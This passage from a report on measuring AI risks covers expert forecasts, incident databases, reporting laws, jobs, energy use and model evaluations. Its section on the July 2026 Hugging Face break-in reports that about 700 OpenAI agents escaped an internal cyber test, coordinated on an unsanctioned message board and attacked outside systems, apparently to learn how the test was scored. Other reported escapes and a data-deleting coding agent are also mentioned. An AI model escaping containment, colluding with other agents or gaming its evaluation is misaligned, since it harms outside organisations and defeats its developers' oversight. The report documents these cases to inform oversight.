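The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. As in the Delphi study, participants estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, but here the term meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. That is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold.

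The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.35%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. For 2100, the summary by Hadshar and the institute gives 12% for experts and about 2% for superforecasters.

The Delphi experts' 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the XPT experts' 0.35%. Asking one group both kinds of question would help show how much of this gap comes from differences in definition. The institute has since come close to doing this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

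In May and June 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The same panel's median forecast for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

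When the threshold changed, the same people's answers within a single survey differed by a factor of between 16 and 200. The factor of 60 between the Delphi study and the XPT is well within that range, and differences in definition could explain most of it.

It probably doesn't explain everything. LEAP's 16% covers every kind of AI accident or attack and needs only 50 deaths, while the Delphi experts gave more than 20% to single risks with a much stricter death threshold. But the Delphi scale also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy, which the LEAP question left out. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, while the Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the average is 10% but the median is 1%.

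Differing definitions can't explain the gap within the XPT, where experts gave a figure 35 times as high as superforecasters did for the same event by the same date.

Question wording can also mislead the people who write the questions. LEAP asked what share of its own panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, and that 23% of the panel would still choose "rapid", would have given the same answer. The institute changed the wording after critics pointed this out, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*.

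### Two years, ten years and longer

LEAP's 2026 survey also shows when experts expect the worst outcomes. These are the median experts' chances of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

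Even with rapid progress, only a tenth of the risk through 2100 falls before the end of 2030. The experts expect smaller disasters sooner. If an event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage happens by 2050, they think there is an even chance that it happens by 2035, most commonly through errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

Their forecasts for cybercrime are for an even sooner date and are easier to check. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031, more than twice the 2025 figure. If it progresses rapidly, the forecast is $70 billion. The experts therefore expect a large rise in either case, and the speed of AI progress accounts for only part of it.

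The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 1,300 leaders and experts on the severity of 33 global risks over the next two years and the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk.

The survey's risk categories overlap, which makes it less clear that respondents see AI as a problem for the 2030s. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second over two years and fourth over ten, and cyber insecurity ranked sixth and eighth. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either saw AI risks as distant or thought of them as part of other risks, such as misinformation and armed conflict. The Delphi panel would count a wave of deepfakes before an election as an AI risk, but a respondent to this survey could easily have put it under misinformation. The AI category may have been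 left with mostly the harms that have not happened yet, which would lower its two-year rank.

Ranks also don't measure how severe each risk is. The fifth-ranked risk could be nearly as severe as the first or much less severe, and a risk can move up the ranking because people worry less about the others.

### Why experts disagree, and whether discussion helps

The XPT's organisers designed it to change participants' minds, and participants had incentives to persuade one another. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, and then joined mixed groups. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports that their views had barely converged after months of debate and millions of words, and that they disagreed most about AI.

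For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them look for the causes of their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the disagreement, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

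The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer when asked about severe harm over the next thousand years, including very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave it a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon harm might come and how severe it might be. People who doubt that AI will take over this century may still support slow, careful preparation for a takeover.

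*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least concerned. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in the argument for loss of control. The survey can't show whether knowing less about these ideas causes the lower concern. People who are already worried are more likely to look for such ideas, and people who find them unconvincing may not read on.

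Other disagreements are more about society than machines. In LEAP, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action before anything could kill 10% of humanity, while others doubted there would be time. In a third kind of dispute, the Delphi experts who commented on AI pursuing its own goals disagreed over whether today's systems have goals at all. One replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's data during a task is pursuing a goal in every sense that matters.

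The Delphi method is good at clearing up misunderstandings through discussion, but discussion can't supply missing evidence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) estimates that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. About half of the uncertainty could therefore remain even if the experts reached full agreement.

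### How earlier forecasts turned out

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, the experts had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average chance of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

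The same thing has happened since. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems worth a million dollars each. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to by 2030, and 60% by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81% for 2040 and the least optimistic quarter 30% or less, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

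AI has also come close to one year-end forecast months early. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert expected AI agents to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

LEAP's experts think a catastrophe this century is five times as likely if AI progress by 2030 is rapid as it is if progress is slow. If they keep underestimating progress, their overall estimates of risk are probably too low by their own reasoning. This evidence does not prove that they have underestimated the danger, since a model can win a mathematics medal without causing harm.

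In the XPT, the institute found no significant link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on any of the long-term risks. Superforecasters did poorly on AI but not on other subjects, so they were about as accurate as experts overall. As individuals, neither group was more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason for governments to consult a panel rather than a single prominent scientist.

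The Delphi study's forecasts can be checked in 2030. If its averages are right and nothing is done about the risks, at least two of the 24 should be expected to have produced a catastrophe by then, though a single event could count for both. Someone would have to decide whether AI caused a given catastrophe, and whether a loss spread over five years counts as one.

### Who is missing from the panels

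Of the Delphi experts who gave their region, 79% were from Europe or North America. Only three were from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa, so the panel could say little about, for example, a mobile-money scam in East Africa or how a government there might respond. Only nine experts worked at frontier AI companies, where people know most about unreleased models, and 12 worked for governments.

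The panel probably leans towards concern. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 invitations, and 163 of those invited took part. Other participants nominated themselves. A researcher who thinks AI risks are exaggerated has little reason to answer three rounds of questions about them, and may lack the two years of risk work needed to qualify. The entry rules also excluded most nurses, teachers and bank fraud investigators, who may see a new harm well before anyone publishes a paper on it.

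LEAP also surveys the public, who thought an AI catastrophe less likely than the experts did but were also less hopeful about AI as a whole. Members of the public gave a 35% chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%. But 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

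## What incident records and public statistics show

Researchers can eventually check forecasts of scams, accidents and job losses against records of what happened. Incident databases list individual cases, mostly taken from the news. Public statistics cover crimes, jobs or electricity use, but usually don't show how much of each total is due to AI.

### From a news story to an incident record

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) leaves most decisions to software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

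1. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one event.
2. The monitor retrieves the events tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
3. A small language model removes events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
4. The models then label each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe only a possible harm, an "incident" becomes a "hazard".
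5. Another model writes a summary and fills in details such as the country, type of harm and severity, using three of the articles.
6. Software finds the ten most similar existing records, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD does not check the stories itself. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate record, so a long-running case may count more than once.

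In November 2026 the OECD's *AIM* held about 18,900 records. One was a clear incident, the conviction of a British man who had used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. The monitor also listed as hazards some events that few people would call near misses, including a German official's forecast that AI might eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts.

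The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, relies on human editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to look for a specific event and to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near misses count only if something outside the system prevented the harm. The editors would record a case in which a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, but usually not one in which a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The database records public allegations and does not judge whether they are true.

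Editors group all articles about the same event under a single incident. The database had 6,173 articles and other reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). It added 148 incidents from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD monitor added roughly 12 times that many records in an average three-month period in 2026.

The smaller database is more selective, but it isn't a representative sample. At least 15 of the 148 incidents came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated election videos there and searched local coverage for earlier cases. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

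MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?* The tracker does not collect its own incidents, so it leaves out any harm missing from the database.

Sorting incidents by severity is also difficult for people. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where zero is the level expected by chance and one is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. A chart of "severe" incidents could look quite different if another expert had rated them.

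### Why more records need not mean more harm

Qiao and colleagues report that the OECD monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards for 2024 and about 4,600 for 2025. That is a rise of about 70%. The 2026 count had already passed 4,600 by the end of August, and at that rate it would reach about 6,900 by the end of the year.

The total number of records can rise whether the rate per user rises or falls. Suppose, using invented user numbers, that 500 million people used AI in 2024 and a billion in 2025. Records per million users would have fallen 15%, from 5.4 to 4.6, while the total rose by 70%. If the number of users had grown only to 650 million, the rate would have risen to 7.1 per million.

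The OECD measures AI incidents as a share of all AI news. According to the monitor's page, that share has fallen, while in an earlier analysis the OECD found it stable. Neither result shows that AI is becoming safer. If newspapers publish more stories about AI companies' stock prices, the share falls even if just as many people are harmed.

Some of the increase may also come from the OECD's switch from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024. The OECD is still reclassifying earlier records. But the AI Incident Database, which uses different methods, has also grown. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that its incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the 2024 total. The OECD's software is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise. Changes in what journalists cover could still explain part of it, because both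 databases depend on the press.

Journalists can report harms they can show to readers, such as fake videos, much more easily than slow changes. About half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database involve systems that generate images, voices or video, according to MIT. Of 988 incidents that the database displays by MIT risk domain, no more than 40 fall under socioeconomic and environmental harm or human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance. Yet most frameworks in the MIT risk repository mention socioeconomic or environmental harm.

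### Fraud, sexual images, mental health and cyberattacks

For some harms, police, charities and companies publish figures that are more useful than a count of news stories. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of its complaints and 4% of reported losses.

The FBI figure has a denominator, but its error is unknown, and the true share could be well above or below 4%. Many victims never report a fraud, and those who do may not know whether a chatbot wrote the messages they received. Others may blame AI for a voice that was a person's impression.

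Surveys give the best measure of the share of people who are victims of sexual deepfakes. UNICEF estimated in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims in the past year. In some of these countries, one child in 25 was a victim. A survey can reach victims who never went to the police, though some may not want to tell an interviewer either. Repeating the survey with the same questions would show whether the problem is growing.

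The United Nations panel reports that AI-generated child sexual abuse material now circulates more often online. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Better searching is unlikely to explain such a large increase. But the charity can count only what its analysts find, and nobody knows the total.

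The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images while checking data for training AI. Amazon found most of them by matching files against known images. The increase in reports therefore shows very little about how much new abuse material people are making with AI.

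The United Nations panel links sycophantic chatbots, which reinforce what a user already believes, to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Atherton's summer list includes lawsuits and news reports that connect chatbots with suicide, delusions and violence. These are allegations, and some of the people involved were already unwell.

In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate shows how often people in distress talk to ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT makes their distress better or worse.

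Individual cases can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. If the same rate applied to 800 million ChatGPT users, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. A 1% change in risk would add or prevent about 720 deaths, and neither effect would be visible in a list of news stories. To detect it, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and do not use chatbots, or run trials.

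AI use in cyberattacks is well documented, but nobody has a good estimate of how common it is. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Atherton also lists a ransomware operation, reported in July 2026, that was run largely by a language model.

In the British government's 2025 survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a cyber breach or attack of some kind in the previous year, but there is no comparable figure for attacks that used AI. A company that receives a well-written phishing email usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI companies can see misuse of their own products, but not of models that criminals have downloaded and run themselves. Tests of what models can do can't supply the missing figure, because they don't measure how often criminals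 use the models.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried out the attack (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents used two models, one of them unreleased, and had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test.

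This case is better documented than most incidents because the victim detected the attack, and OpenAI published a technical report and let METR investigate independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. The break-in is beyond doubt, but the motive is inferred from the agents' behaviour and written reasoning.

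This one case is enough to show that AI agents can attack outside computers without a person telling them to, and that a leading company's test environment can fail to contain them. It also shows that large numbers of agents can join in behaviour that their developer did not intend.

But one case can't show how often agents escape, because the rate depends on whether companies ran 100 comparable tests or 100,000. The break-in also doesn't show that agents could keep their access while people tried to remove them, which would matter more for loss of control.

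Other incidents make it less likely that the break-in was a fluke. Qiao and colleagues cite three cases at Anthropic in which badly configured tests let models reach and affect outside systems. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and that an OpenAI agent breached a website for Australian Medicare statistics. Escapes have therefore involved models from at least three companies. To estimate how often escapes happen, researchers would also need to know how many tests ended without one.

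### Who has to report an incident

OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and then did so by writing to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's attacks, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The public record still depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose, although several governments now have reporting laws. Fischer and Presta describe these rules as of late November 2026:

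| Place | Deadline for developers of the most capable models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Without undue delay | In force |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | Start in early 2027 |
| US federal government | No clear duty to report | None |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met that definition.

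Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to one of four kinds of harm (DLA Piper, 2025): death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face attack arguably falls outside this definition. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the attack, but that future incidents may not qualify. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

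OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The EU had gained the power to enforce its rules on AI models only in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, could open in December, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

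Companies might report more incidents if they did not fear that a report would count against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a reporting form and says that filling it in is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a company that expects an investigation may still hesitate to report more than the law requires.

In July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Australia has since announced a regulator that will require rapid reports and impose penalties. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

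The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents on its common reporting form, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. These changes would make the monitor less dependent on the press. But a common form can't reveal incidents that companies aren't legally required to report and journalists don't discover.

### Jobs

Incident databases are particularly bad at measuring job losses. The OECD monitor lists 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an AI incident, but Qantas was also outsourcing the work to Accenture in India. The record doesn't show how many of the jobs Qantas would have kept without AI.

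Economists use employment records instead, and often compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford University, August 2026) covers the United States, and *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) covers Denmark. The Banque de France published *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* in October 2026. Head Topics reported Statistics Canada's results in November, and Qiao and colleagues summarise an August study by the Bank of Korea.

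| Country | What the study measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment at ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs | Their peers | 19% lower |
| Denmark | Pay and hours of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations | Workers who adopted chatbots and those who did not | No significant effect; changes above 1% ruled out |
| France | Permanent hiring of young people | More and less exposed occupations | Larger fall in exposed occupations; no discernible fall in total headcount |
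| Canada | Hiring | More and less exposed jobs | No broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially |
| South Korea | Employment by age and industry, June 2022 to June 2026 | Young people and people in their fifties | Young people lost 268,000 jobs in exposed industries; older people gained jobs there |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. A firm with 100 employees might normally lose and hire ten people a year. If it loses and hires only eight, hiring falls by 20% but headcount stays at 100. Young people looking for a first job would notice the change even if the firm's existing employees didn't. This could explain how hiring fell in France without a visible fall in headcount.

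The American figure of 19% is a gap in employment between young people in exposed occupations and a comparison group. It does not necessarily mean that 19% of young people's jobs in those occupations were lost. The gap would be 19% if employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 81 while the comparison group stayed at 100, but also if exposed employment fell to 90 and the comparison group grew to 111. The second case would involve about half as many lost jobs.

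The Danish study comes closest to measuring the effect of AI itself, because Humlum and Vestergaard knew which workers used chatbots. They linked surveys from 2023 and 2024 to official records of pay and hours. But their data are from before capable AI agents were common, and a study of people who already have jobs can easily miss people who were never hired. Its results therefore don't contradict the later American and French findings.

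In South Korea, 94% of the fall in young people's employment was in industries with high exposure to AI. The significance of this figure depends on what share of young workers those industries employed at the start. If it was 60%, the losses were heavily concentrated there, but if it was 90%, the losses were almost proportional to the industries' share of young workers. South Korea also has fewer young people each year, which reduces youth employment with or without AI. The Bank of Korea acknowledges that its study can't separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in how firms hire.

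In the Canadian comparison, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, must explain at least some of the decline. A study of exposed jobs alone could have attributed the whole decline to AI.

The American and French results are good evidence that young people in exposed occupations are doing worse than others, but weaker evidence that AI is the cause, since higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic may have hurt those occupations more. None of the five studies shows that AI has caused a general fall in employment. Governments could learn more by asking firms when they adopted AI, what they use it for and whom they hired before and after.

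### Energy and water

Electricity use should be easier to measure, because someone pays for every unit. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. Both figures include work other than AI, such as storing photographs, streaming films and running banks' computers. AI companies know the most about AI's share, but few publish it.

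Some companies publish estimates of the electricity or water a chatbot uses to answer a single question. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. The electricity figure would have been 0.10 watt-hours if Google had counted only active AI chips. A month earlier, the French company Mistral reported that a one-page answer from its chatbot used 45 millilitres of water, more than 170 times Google's figure.

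Mistral commissioned a life-cycle assessment, which also covers things like manufacturing the hardware, while Google counted the water its data centres consumed. The answers may also have differed in length. The gap therefore doesn't show that Mistral's model is 170 times as wasteful, and without a common standard, a customer can't use these numbers to choose between the two.

The choice of boundary also affects national totals. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion more. Two correct totals could therefore differ by a factor of about 13, depending on whether they include the water used to generate electricity.

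Even a perfect life-cycle total would leave out where the water and electricity came from. Using a litre of water matters more in a desert than beside a large lake, and a data centre can strain a local grid while using a tiny share of a country's electricity. Norway announced restrictions on new data centres in November 2026 because it feared power shortages and higher prices. It could base that decision on forecasts for its own grid, without knowing how much energy a chatbot uses per answer.

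## What tests of AI models show

Researchers test new AI systems under controlled conditions to learn what they might do before people start using them, which incident records can't show. The quality of these tests varies widely. Tests of face recognition have well-understood error rates, while researchers still disagree about how to measure bias in a chatbot.

### Face recognition

Face recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. It can make a false match, mistaking two people for one, or a false non-match, failing to recognise that both photographs show the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so a useful test has to report both.

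*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a NIST study, measured how face recognition errors vary with age, sex and race. According to NIST, the study tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an example in which the false match rate was 0.01% for white men, 0.025% for black men and 0.1% for black women. At these rates, if 100,000 people from each group tried to get through a passport gate with another group member's passport, the gate would let through 10 white men, 25 black men and 100 black women. The association, which represents security companies, points out that even the highest of these rates is only one in 1,000.

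A false match rate of one in 1,000 is high when police search a large database. If they compare a photograph of a black woman with those of 10,000 other black women, they should expect about ten false matches. A similar search for a white man would produce about one. These estimates assume that the software compares photographs one pair at a time. Some search algorithms work differently and need separate tests. NIST warns that errors in database searches could lead to false accusations. In 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a search wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a man in security footage.

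NIST still publishes results for new algorithms in *FRTE Demographics*. Testers set each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is three in 100,000, which makes the algorithms comparable. They then calculate the rate for people from five regions, in five age groups and of both sexes. They use good photographs, so bad lighting can't explain the differences in false matches. False non-matches depend much more on the photograph, and a badly lit picture of someone with dark skin can cause one.

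Face recognition does well on most of the five questions of measurement maturity. People can agree on what counts as an error, because NIST knows who is in each photograph. The number of comparisons provides a denominator for error rates, and the tests are large enough to measure rare errors. Buyers can reduce errors by choosing a better algorithm, since NIST found that the most equitable algorithms for database searches were also among the most accurate. The link to real harm is weaker, because a false match rate doesn't show how many innocent people the police arrest. That number also depends on the quality of security footage and on whether detectives look for other evidence.

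### Bias in chatbots

Bias in chatbots is much harder to measure, partly because people disagree about what an unbiased answer would be. Nearly nine in ten American nurses are women. If a chatbot writes 100 stories about American nurses, its developer could aim for 50 about women, to avoid reinforcing a stereotype, or nearly 90, to reflect the workforce.

Some tests have clearer right answers but cover less. Researchers can give a chatbot the same CV under different names and compare its ratings. They can also describe a theft, mention a teenager and a pensioner who were nearby, and ask who did it. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A cautious chatbot could pass the theft test and still rate CVs unfairly, so a company that chooses its own tests can pick those its product does best on. Neither test measures how many job applicants a biased chatbot has harmed.

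### Cyberattacks

Hacking skills are easier to score because an attack on a computer either works or fails. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

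These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps. AISI therefore builds simulated company networks and tells a model to take them over. An attack on its first network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI has since built harder networks:

| Model | Simulated network | Runs solved |
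|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The improvement from three to six solves in ten runs on The Last Ones could be luck, since a model that solved the network 45% of the time could easily get either score. The difference between the models on Zero Energy is far too large to be luck.

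The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits known flaws. The evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws was weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so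 they may have found more flaws because they searched harder. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The newest results are from December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building the network and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Constantin also reports a misconfiguration in the testing, which is a good reason to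 repeat the test on a second hardened network.

OpenAI found in July that its models could not attack a well-defended target alone. The Zero Energy result suggests that this finding is out of date, at least for simulated networks. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two testers may mean different things by "hardened". The definition matters because a model can reach OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI considers that both Astra models meet this threshold.

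Governments can also use these tests to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare. Criminals can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. AISI does not know whether downloadable models will catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview, which made a larger jump. If they do, hospitals and small firms have months rather than years to fix weak networks.

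### How long a task AI can complete

To measure the task lengths behind the OECD's scenarios, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Where nobody has succeeded, an expert estimates the time. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results. METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to:

$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

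Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *β* is 1, the agent would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. An agent with an *h* of eight hours could therefore still be too unreliable to do two-hour tasks alone.

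A task length of eight hours also doesn't mean that AI can do a normal day's work in an office. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and that METR times people who are new to the project. An employee who already knew the software would often be faster.

METR's estimates are least certain for the best models. METR counts only 31 of its 228 tasks as taking eight hours or more. The confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it. The time people take on a task also varies a lot, and METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length.

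The fitted curve can give a lower estimate when a model's results improve. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks about 12 hours long. When METR changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell to nine hours, because the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

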